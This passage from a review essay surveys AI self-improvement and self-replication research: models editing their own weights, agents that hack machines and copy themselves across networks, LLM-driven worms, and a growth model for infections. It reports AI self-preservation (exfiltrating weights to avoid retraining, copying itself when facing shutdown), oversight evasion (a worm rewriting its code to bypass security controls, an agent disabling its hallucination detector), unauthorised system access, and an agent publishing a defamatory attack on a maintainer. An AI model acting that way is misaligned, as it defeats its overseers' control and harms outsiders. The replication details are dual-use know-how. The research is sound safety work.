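In ordinary training, an algorithm computes gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, and then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and settings, but the training algorithm still adjusted the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) removed that algorithm. They let Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, use Python code to write new values into its own weights, and blocked it from computing gradients.

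The task was to solve mathematics problems within 16,384 tokens. The model often reached a result but failed to stop, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times and never gave its answer. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice problems and could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times.

It judged its edits with a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. If each version answers problem *i* *n* times, the effect on that problem is:

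d(i) = (correct answers with the edit − correct answers without it) / n

The estimated effect of the edit is the average of d(i) over all problems. Because both versions attempt the same problems, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, which makes small gains easier to detect.

In one session, the model compared its internal state on 20 answers that finished with its state on 20 that ran out of tokens. It took the direction between the two averages, *u*, and edited two matrices in layer 8:

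W → W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

This reduces each matrix's output along that direction by 5%. Across three paired tests, 24 answers went from wrong to right and 11 went from right to wrong. On 490 held-out problems, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on the held-out problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The best edit only added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of one type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens.

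Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on each other. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but if the sessions were independent, three edits of different quality would appear in ascending order by chance one time in six. The result is good evidence of self-improvement, but not of recursive self-improvement.

The gain also seems to come largely from removing an obstacle to skills the model already had. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an attempt to add new skills, though with one model editing another rather than itself. Claude Code wrote extra components into a small open model's weights, which gave the small model specific abilities without making it better in general.

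### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a deliberately damaged copy of itself. They replaced eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random noise 200 times larger than the matrix's normal variation. The copy then solved none of the problems. The undamaged model did the reasoning and took all its measurements from the copy. It was told only that some values were corrupt.

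The model found that the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical size, compared with at most 162 times in the others it checked. It then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so capping the others reduced it. The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. Noise this large is easy to find by comparing weights, and weaker noise didn't break the model, so a subtler fault would be a harder test.

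Smaller models from the same family did much worse:

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing its damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Fell to 0% in its own tests, then withdrew its edits | Stayed at 0% |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest model took measurements first and based its edits on them. But Fan and colleagues gave the smaller models only one session each on their own weights. The largest model also withdrew its edit when it had the same 16,384-token limit. It succeeded in a second session with a 4,096-token limit, which made each test faster and left time for more tests. The damaged copy is therefore better evidence that this ability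 depends on scale.

Fan and colleagues argue that people can read such edits and undo them like a commit. This is an advantage over training, which can change billions of values at once. But a reviewer who reads that an edit added 0.5 to a setting can't tell from that how the model will now respond to a dangerous request. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety and having a person approve it before use.

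*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that is already at work. The agent acts with fixed weights during the "day", then studies the record of its work and edits its weights at "night". The only outside signal is whether it completed each task, so an edit that made it complete more tasks by taking more risks could look like an improvement.

### SIA changes both the harness and the weights

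SIA (Self Improving AI) is an open-source project from Hexo Labs, released under the permissive MIT licence. The paper *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) describes a loop in which one agent does a task and a second, the feedback agent, reads a full log of its work, then either rewrites the first agent's harness or retrains its model. The first agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Retraining uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so an owner can restore the old model by removing the added weights.

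One test was to match Chinese criminal cases with the right charge out of 191. The previous best accuracy was 45.0%. Changes to the harness raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, largely by building a conventional text classifier. When progress stalled, the feedback agent switched to retraining, which raised accuracy to 70.1%. But the retraining rewarded scripts for their results on the same test cases used for the final score, so 70.1% probably overstates how well the system would do on new cases. *SIA-W*, a conference paper on the same approach, reports a gain of 16 percentage points from adding retraining, instead of 20.

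SIA also cut the running time of a GPU program used in predicting protein structures to 1,017 microseconds, from a previous best of 1,161. Hebbar and colleagues compare the starting agent, harness changes alone, and harness changes combined with retraining. The comparison shows that retraining improved on harness changes alone, but not what retraining would achieve without them.

The name "Self-Improving AI" is somewhat misleading, because the feedback agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights never change. It therefore doesn't get better at improving the other agent, however much that agent gains. In the public repository, hexo-ai's *SIA (Self-Improving AI)*, the commands on the front page run the harness loop on hosted models, and none of the options listed there starts weight training.

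*Frontis-MA1* comes closer to an agent that could improve itself. It is an open-weight, 35-billion-parameter model built for machine-learning engineering and released with its code. On held-out research tasks, the system matched the best known result 50% of the time with the untrained model and 70% of the time with Frontis-MA1. An owner could ask the model to improve a copy of its own weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

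### Autoresearch improves a different model

In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released in March, an agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the result improves, then tries another, and can continue all night without supervision. The agent does not modify itself, though the process can look like self-improvement.

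Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes to Karpathy's small open-source model, nanochat, and found about 20 that helped, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Together, those 20 or so changes cut the time to train nanochat to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. They also worked on a version with twice as many layers.

As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the autoresearch agent was improving a different and much less sophisticated model than the one it ran on. The model proposing the changes was unchanged after 700 experiments. For this to become self-modification, the improved model would have to run the next round, and a model at GPT-2's level is far too weak for that. The discoveries could still help indirectly if a company used them to train the agent's successor.

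doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a more ambitious version. An agent watches nanochat's internal state during training and can change its data, objective, update rule or architecture before the run ends. In the nanochat experiment, too, the network that changes is separate from the agent.

### The computing required

These projects use very little computing power compared with training a leading model. Fan and colleagues report that each of the sessions that produced their largest gains took a few hours on one GPU. According to Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a full nanochat training run takes about two hours on eight Nvidia H100s, which are GPUs commonly used for AI.

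An H100 GPU can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usually used for training, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. The estimates below assume that every GPU is an H100 running at full speed, so they are upper limits on the projects' compute. They also assume that training a leading model takes 10^26 operations, a threshold some laws use to identify the most capable models.

| Work | H100-hours | Operations |
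|---|---:|---:|
| One weight-editing session, assuming five hours | 5 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| One PostTrainBench attempt | 10 | 3.6 × 10^19 |
| Training nanochat to GPT-2's level | 16 | 5.8 × 10^19 |
| 700 five-minute autoresearch trials on one GPU | 58 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| A leading model | 28 million | 10^26 |

Even the autoresearch trials would use only about 1/480,000 of the leading model's total computing. The estimates exclude the computing used by any hosted model that directs the work and by the original training of downloaded models such as Qwen3.5 27B. That earlier training is the main reason editing or retraining a downloaded model takes so little computing. None of these projects could train a leading model from scratch with this much computing. But a single GPU is enough to change how a capable open-weight model behaves, so computing power is a much weaker barrier to self-retraining than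 access to the weights or the skill to improve them.

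## Experiments on self-replication with downloadable models

An agent that can overwrite its model's weights file can usually copy the file too. If it gets the copy running on another machine, it has made a full replica. Automaton copies only its harness, so the evidence on full replicas comes from safety researchers who built agents to test whether full replication works. Their early tests measured separate skills. By 2026 they were giving agents open-weight models and networks of test machines to spread through.

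### Four skills, then a whole copy

To replicate, an agent has to obtain money or computing power, obtain its own weights, get a copy running on a new computer, and keep its access to that computer. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested these four skills with 201 tasks. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the models of the time were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

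These results are now mostly of historical interest, and testing tasks separately measured the ability to self-replicate only indirectly. An agent that completed each of the four parts 80% of the time would complete all four in a row only 41% of the time. The Institute warned that passing every task wouldn't guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai connected 32 models to a simple harness and told each system to replicate itself, without explaining how. To make a complete copy, the system had to log in to a second machine, transfer its code and weights, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in at least one of ten trials. The success rate rose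 with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

Critics replied that copying is easy when the agent has access to the target machine. Both "machines" were software compartments on one physical server, and the agent had permission to use the target. Moving files and starting a program that already works elsewhere is routine for a coding agent. An ordinary computer virus could also carry a model, so a successful copy is weak evidence of danger. Pan and colleagues point out that their agents had to discover what the target lacked and get a working service running, which takes more than copying a file. That is fair, but the experiment did not test the hardest part, getting onto a machine whose owner doesn't want the agent there.

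The count of 11 is also rough. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so some of the 21 failures may have been due to chance.

### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research in Berkeley, also tested whether an agent could break into the machine it copied itself to. Each trial used two isolated machines. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness. They prompted the agent to break in, find login details stored there, and install a working copy of the model and its harness, but didn't tell it what the weakness was or how to transfer and set up the model. A trial counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

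The team ran more than 1,000 trials. The table covers those with the first target. Some models often refused the task, so the table gives the success rate with and without refusals.

| Model | Weights it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
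| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |

The most quoted figure, 81% for Opus 4.6, doesn't measure self-replication. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so Claude installed Qwen, whose weights were already on the first machine. If Anthropic had closed the account halfway through, Claude would have stopped. The figure is better read as an estimate of what downloadable models will manage once they are as capable as Opus 4.6, which is how Air and colleagues use it.

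The result for Qwen3.6-27B is more important because that model copied itself. It runs on a single data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. It succeeded in 16 of 48 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47%. It tied with GPT-5.4, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable, because the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent while GPT and Claude did everything in one session.

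The success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5 succeeded in none of the 47 trials in which it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 12 of 36. Better hacking explains almost none of the Claude improvement. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every trial, but it transferred the weights in only 22% of them, compared with 97% for Opus 4.6. The newer model was better at moving a very large set of files and getting a model server running, which is ordinary system administration. Companies want their agents to be good at that, so this part of replication will probably keep getting easier whether or not anyone is trying to build a replicator.

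Refusals offer little protection. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of the trials in the table, but it did so inconsistently, and its answer depended on how the researchers described the task. Irregular found that retraining can remove refusals. The column without refusals is therefore the right one for judging what a determined person could do.

### From one copy to a chain

A replicator has to produce copies that can themselves replicate. Air and colleagues tested this by using a successful copy to attack a new target with a different weakness, and then repeating the step. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of trials at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one attempt at each stage, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three.

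The researchers also ran a chain without stopping between stages. They started Qwen3.6-27B with one prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India without human help. They ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. They had arranged in advance which machine each copy would attack next. One complete chain shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

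In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks and can be stopped by fixing the vulnerabilities they exploit, but this one used a language model to work out an attack for each machine. The worm and its copies had a week to spread through a test network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simulated smart devices. On average over 15 runs, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

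The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. Copies on machines with a GPU ran the model locally. Copies on weaker machines had only the harness and sent their prompts to the machines with GPUs. A harness-only copy therefore doesn't need an account with a model company, and a few copies that run the model can serve many that don't.

Individual attacks often failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of completing a full attack at about 37%, and notes that ready-made tools helped with the copying. But the worm could try again, and if attempts were independent, its chance of success would rise to 60% after two attempts and 75% after three. This is roughly how an attacker that often fails can still take over 62% of a network.

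Guan and colleagues attribute much of the result to the harness. They argue that small models already reason well enough for such attacks and mainly lack specialist knowledge, which a harness can supply when it is needed. If so, testing a model without a harness can badly underestimate what it can do as part of a good agent.

A few times, after failed attempts, the worm also rewrote parts of its own program to get around security controls on the machine it was using, although nobody had told it to improve its code. To guard against this, Guan and colleagues had put every important control outside the virtual machines, where the agent couldn't reach it. They have withheld the worm's code from the public.

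### Cheap devices at home

All these copies needed at least one expensive GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether household electronics would be enough. They tested the parts of the problem separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including unfamiliar ones.

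*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two further tests. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory. The model ran, but slowly. In the other, they placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, and instructed it to find the rest, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

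Models small enough for cheap devices can't yet complete the whole self-replication task. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. Other researchers will be able to check the first part of the forecast in a few weeks. The second part is less certain, because a model that matches GLM-5.2 on a simplified test may still be unable to survive on other people's devices.

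Small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This bears directly on self-modification because each generation inherited what earlier ones had learned, even though the weights didn't change. Automaton's design allows something similar, since a parent writes its child's first prompt.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the worm, that its instructions told it to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote. The Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified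 and present small replicators as a forecast, so Kurtzer's criticism applies more to the headlines than to their claim. Many cheap devices in real use are also poorly secured. But an agent that has to find a way past security will succeed less often than one that needs no login, and the tests don't measure how much less.

### When a population grows or dies out

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on home devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it has no central point. Whether it would spread depends on how quickly people remove it, which is the same condition that Qu and colleagues set for families of self-funding agents. A simple model makes this precise. Let *T* be the time in which the number of infected devices would double if nobody removed any, and *H* the time in which owners and defenders clear half of the devices infected at a given moment.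 Then after *t* days the number is:

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T − t/H)

The population grows if *H* is longer than *T* and shrinks if it is shorter. Suppose that 100 devices are infected and that *T* is three days:

| Time to clear half the infected devices | Infected devices after 30 days |
|---|---:|
| Nobody clears any | 102,400 |
| 10 days | 12,800 |
| 3 days | 100 |
| 2 days | 3 |

Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. If companies cleared each machine as soon as they detected the intrusion, the population would still grow to 128 times its size in a month. Households would probably be slower, since hardly anyone checks a TV box for intruders, although a manufacturer could clear many boxes at once with an automatic update.

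Growth also slows as suitable devices run out. If only a share *s* of them is still open to infection, the rate of new infections is multiplied by *s*, and the population stops growing when *s* falls to *T*/*H*. With a doubling time of three days and a clearing time of ten, this threshold is 30%, so securing 70% of the devices beforehand would prevent an outbreak. If infections and removals happen at random, a population that starts from a single infected device has a 30% chance (again *T*/*H*) of dying out early, while for one that starts from 100 devices the chance is practically zero.

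The other experiments imply faster spread. Guan and colleagues' worm went from one machine to about 20 in a week, an average doubling time of roughly 1.6 days, with nobody removing it. Each copy in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third succeeded, the population would double about every two and a half hours, and no human team could clear half the machines that quickly. But those copies needed servers with powerful GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding enough reachable, vulnerable ones would be the main obstacle. A replicator that needs such servers could spread quickly but soon run out of targets. One small enough to run on home devices would have far more targets, though it would spread more slowly.

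### Defences, hardware and motive

None of the tests included serious defences. The Palisade targets had no web application firewall or intrusion detection system, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. In Guan and colleagues' network, every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and nobody was defending the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly" in a remark to The Guardian quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

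Air and colleagues reply that hacking ability is improving independently, and that their main contribution is what happens after the break-in. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it means that 33% can't be taken as the success rate against real companies. Guan and colleagues say they wanted to test how the agent reasons about realistic weaknesses, not how well it finds rare targets or hides. They add that outdated software and bad configurations are common in corporate networks. Their worm also read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended, and exploited them, so an organisation that takes weeks to install updates would be exposed to this kind of attack.

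It is harder to judge how easily this copying would be detected. Copying Qwen3.5-122B-A10B requires moving about 119 gigabytes, and anyone monitoring the GPU would see a sudden load. Air and colleagues answer that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that their agents used several different methods. In some trials, an agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide. A real attacker would presumably add one, so a real worm may be more dangerous in this respect than the one they tested.

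The hardware limits differ from study to study, so combining the most worrying result of each would be a mistake. Air and colleagues showed full copying between GPU servers. Guan and colleagues showed spread to weak machines that used a GPU elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman ran a model on TV boxes, but the worm in their network test didn't have to break in. None of these experiments had a small model find, enter and take over ordinary home devices by itself.

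The agents also had no motive of their own, because their instructions told them to replicate or spread. Air and colleagues say they measured whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try. They report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have provoked related behaviour. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

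Air and colleagues argue that training agents for long projects could strengthen such tendencies, because an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, but this remains a prediction. A person can already give an agent the motive by writing it into the prompt. The outside experts Live Science interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals doing this than about an agent acting alone.

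### Outside the laboratory

Harness-only copying already happens on commercial servers, if Fortune Cat's account of its 371 children is accurate. None of these studies documents a full replica spreading to machines without their owners' consent, which would be much more serious. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) likewise notes that the Anthropic research didn't demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild. Criminals' use of AI was also fairly crude as recently as June, when a researcher said in Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that much of the AI-generated malware in circulation wasn't very good.

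The closest events have been accidents during security testing. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Days earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models.

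## What the projects have in common and whether they add to risk

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Ouroboros, yoyo, Automaton and SIA differ in what they change, who pays for them and how much anyone has measured.

| Project | What it changes | What decides whether a change lasts | Who pays | Who can stop it | What its developers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Harness code | Any version that runs and can edit code stays; high scorers have more descendants | Research team | The researchers, or the model company | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0% to 50.0% |
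| Ouroboros | Prompts, tools and core code | Review by several models | Owner | The owner, or the model company unless the model runs locally | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 86.74%, with evolution off |
| yoyo | Source code, notes and some skills | The program builds and its tests pass | Developer and sponsors | The developer, GitHub or the model company | Size of the code and number of tests |
| Automaton | Code, tools, schedule and identity file | No test of each edit; the agent stops when its money runs out | The agent in theory, its owner in practice | Conway, or any other firm it depends on | No verified profit |
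| SIA | Harness and weights of a separate agent | Score from a fixed grader | Hexo Labs | Whoever runs it, the GPU host or the model company | Choosing criminal charges: 13.5% to 70.1% |

None of the five teams trained its project's main model from scratch. Four of the projects normally use hosted commercial models, and SIA retrains an open-weight one. The harness still matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's starting agent and its best descendant on SWE-bench Verified with three different models:

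| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The three models scored about the same with the simple starting harness, but with the evolved one, the best and worst were more than 26 points apart. A poor harness can therefore hide much of what a model can do, and self-modification can reveal it.

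But a good harness written by people can do the same. In tests that gave both agents the same model, *Ouroboros* reports 58.2% on SWE-bench Pro against 59.4% for OpenAI's Codex. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, Ouroboros scored 78.2% and Claude Code scored 78.8%. Anyone can already use Codex or Claude Code, so a self-modifying project adds risk only through what it can or will do that an ordinary agent with the same model would not.

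### The case for concern

These projects get stronger whenever a model company releases a better model, because the owner can switch models by changing one setting. The agent may then become better both at its work and at editing itself. Switching the DGM's evolved agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score by 9.5 points without further evolution. A switch also makes earlier safety tests less informative. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon*, a blog post for companies that might deploy such agents, warns that the system they evaluate won't be the one running six months later.

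Ordinary agents also benefit from the same new models, however, and so do the people who defend computers. A self-modifying agent adds risk only if it gains more from the models than ordinary agents and defenders do, or if people watch it less closely than they watch ordinary agents. The second seems more plausible. Nobody has to approve each of yoyo's or Hope's commits, while many people who use an ordinary coding agent read its changes before accepting them.

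Forks can also drop the safeguards. The agent yoyo is not allowed to change seven of its 14 skills, but anyone who copies the repository can. Conway Research describes Automaton's three laws as "immutable", though the project's licence lets anyone delete them.

Forking one of these projects gives a malicious person limited help. yoyo started with about 200 lines of code and Agentity is a single file, so someone who wants an agent without rules can write one in an afternoon. A fork mainly saves the work of building a large, reliable harness. I worry more about careless owners, who might turn off a review step because it is slow or costs money. As long as they use a hosted model, the model's refusals and the hosting company's monitoring still apply, because neither is part of the code they copied.

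A more distinctive worry is that selection can favour behaviour nobody wanted. The DGM gave a perfect score to an agent that had disabled the detector for its hallucinations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow, and found that some, even with leading models, became less safe, exploited their reward or created insecure tools. Extra instructions in the prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. SIA carries a further risk because the same grader guides both its harness edits and its training. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the edits and the training can adapt to each other, so the agent does well with that grader but fails when anything changes.

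*The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* connects the DGM's cheating with an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat during training deliberately sabotaged a research codebase in 12% of interactions. That connection is weak for most of these projects. The DGM never changed its model's weights, so its agents couldn't have learned to cheat this way. The experiment is more relevant to SIA and other systems that retrain a model.

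Selection by income could do more damage, because fraud can pay. Automaton's rules require an agent to "accept death rather than violate Law One", but an agent that obeys may leave fewer descendants than one that doesn't. Suppose that 1% of agents cheat customers, that their descendants do the same, and that the ratio of cheats to honest agents grows by 10% a week. Cheats would become the majority after a little over 48 weeks.

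For this to happen, the agents have to support themselves for almost a year and pass the behaviour on to their children. Nobody has shown that Automatons do either. There is good evidence that selection by benchmark score can reward cheating, but the danger from selection by income is still theoretical.

People who run these agents also usually have no duty to report AI incidents. Publishing the code partly makes up for this. Most of what outsiders know about yoyo's faults comes from the journal and commit history that its developer makes public. But the owner of a private copy needn't publish anything and may not notice that something went wrong.

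Finally, many weak attempts can make one success likely. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of causing a serious incident in a year, the probability of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 5,000 agents and a probability of one in 10,000 each, the formula gives 39%. With a probability of one in a million each, it gives 0.5%. Nobody knows the true probability, so the formula mainly shows how much the result depends on it.

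The agents aren't independent either, because most use one of a few models. An obstacle that stops one agent will often stop them all, and a new model that overcomes it could make thousands of copies more dangerous at once. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary agents, which are far more numerous. If self-modifying agents made up 1% of all unattended agents and were no more dangerous than the rest, they would cause about 1% of the incidents.

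### Why they may matter little

One reason to expect little harm is that changes to a harness can't make up for everything a model lacks. Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM as "inherently limited" by its model. In SIA's tests, progress from harness changes stalled on all three tasks. On the GPU program, harness changes alone made the code only 1.14 times as fast as the starting version, while adding retraining made it about 14 times as fast.

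This limit isn't always firm. One of SIA's tasks was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Harness changes raised the score from 0.048 to 0.241. After retraining, the model added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negatives, and the score rose to 0.289. The harness could have included those lines from the start, but no earlier version did. A stronger model might have added them without retraining. If the model is open-weight, its owner can also raise the limit without anyone's permission, by retraining the model or replacing it with a better one.

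Money is another constraint. Most agents that were supposed to support themselves have failed, and a long run on a hosted model is expensive. A home computer that draws 300 watts can run an open-weight model for about $1.20 of electricity a day, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A day of continuous use would cost $24 at the hosted price for MiniMax M2.5, although the home computer would probably have to run a smaller and slower model. An agent's owner still has to pay for the electricity, unless the agent runs on other people's machines without permission, in which case the owner needs little money.

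Companies can also cut off agents that use their hosted models if they notice a problem, but this is harder when an agent uses models from several companies. yologdev, the account behind yoyo, publishes a script for yoyo's sessions that requires an Anthropic key but also accepts a fallback provider. The yoyo program works with 12 types of provider, including Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer. Identity checks can also hinder agents, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that agents in earlier replication tests struggled with them. But an owner can pass the check for the agent, and Conway Cloud doesn't require a person to set up an account.

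No company can cut off a model that runs locally. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that once developers release a dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Home devices would be even harder to monitor, but according to Zhou and Freeman, the small models that fit on them still make mistakes when combining the steps of replication. The argument that someone can switch these agents off holds for now for most of the projects as people normally run them, but it is already false for a capable open-weight agent on its owner's server.

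Criminals don't need any of these projects. Computer worms are decades old, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat from self-replicating AI "less novel than it seems". Air and colleagues think that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. Such a person needs a model, a harness and some hacking tools, and would gain little from yoyo's ability to add features to itself. This is a good reason to think the projects add little to deliberate crime, but it doesn't apply to accidents involving well-meaning owners.

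The large companies are automating AI research on a far greater scale. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026) that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, while people direct the experiments.

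METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two (described in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, this means AI added about 0.8 years of progress in a year. But Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, in the same month as its planned stock-market listing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, but isn't "a great leap".

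Even if METR's estimate is much too high, none of the five projects has anything comparable. At its average rate, Hope spends about $250,000 a year on models, perhaps the cost of one engineer at a leading company, and it can't train the next Claude. Small teams can modify open-weight models, but they lack the computing power to build the strongest models. People worried about AI that builds its own successors should therefore focus mainly on the large companies. A badly supervised hobby agent can still harm the people it encounters.

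### An agent that attacked a maintainer

No published account of the five projects describes serious harm to outsiders. The best-documented case from a related system involves the personal assistant OpenClaw.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, closed the proposal. Simon Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh as prejudiced. The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

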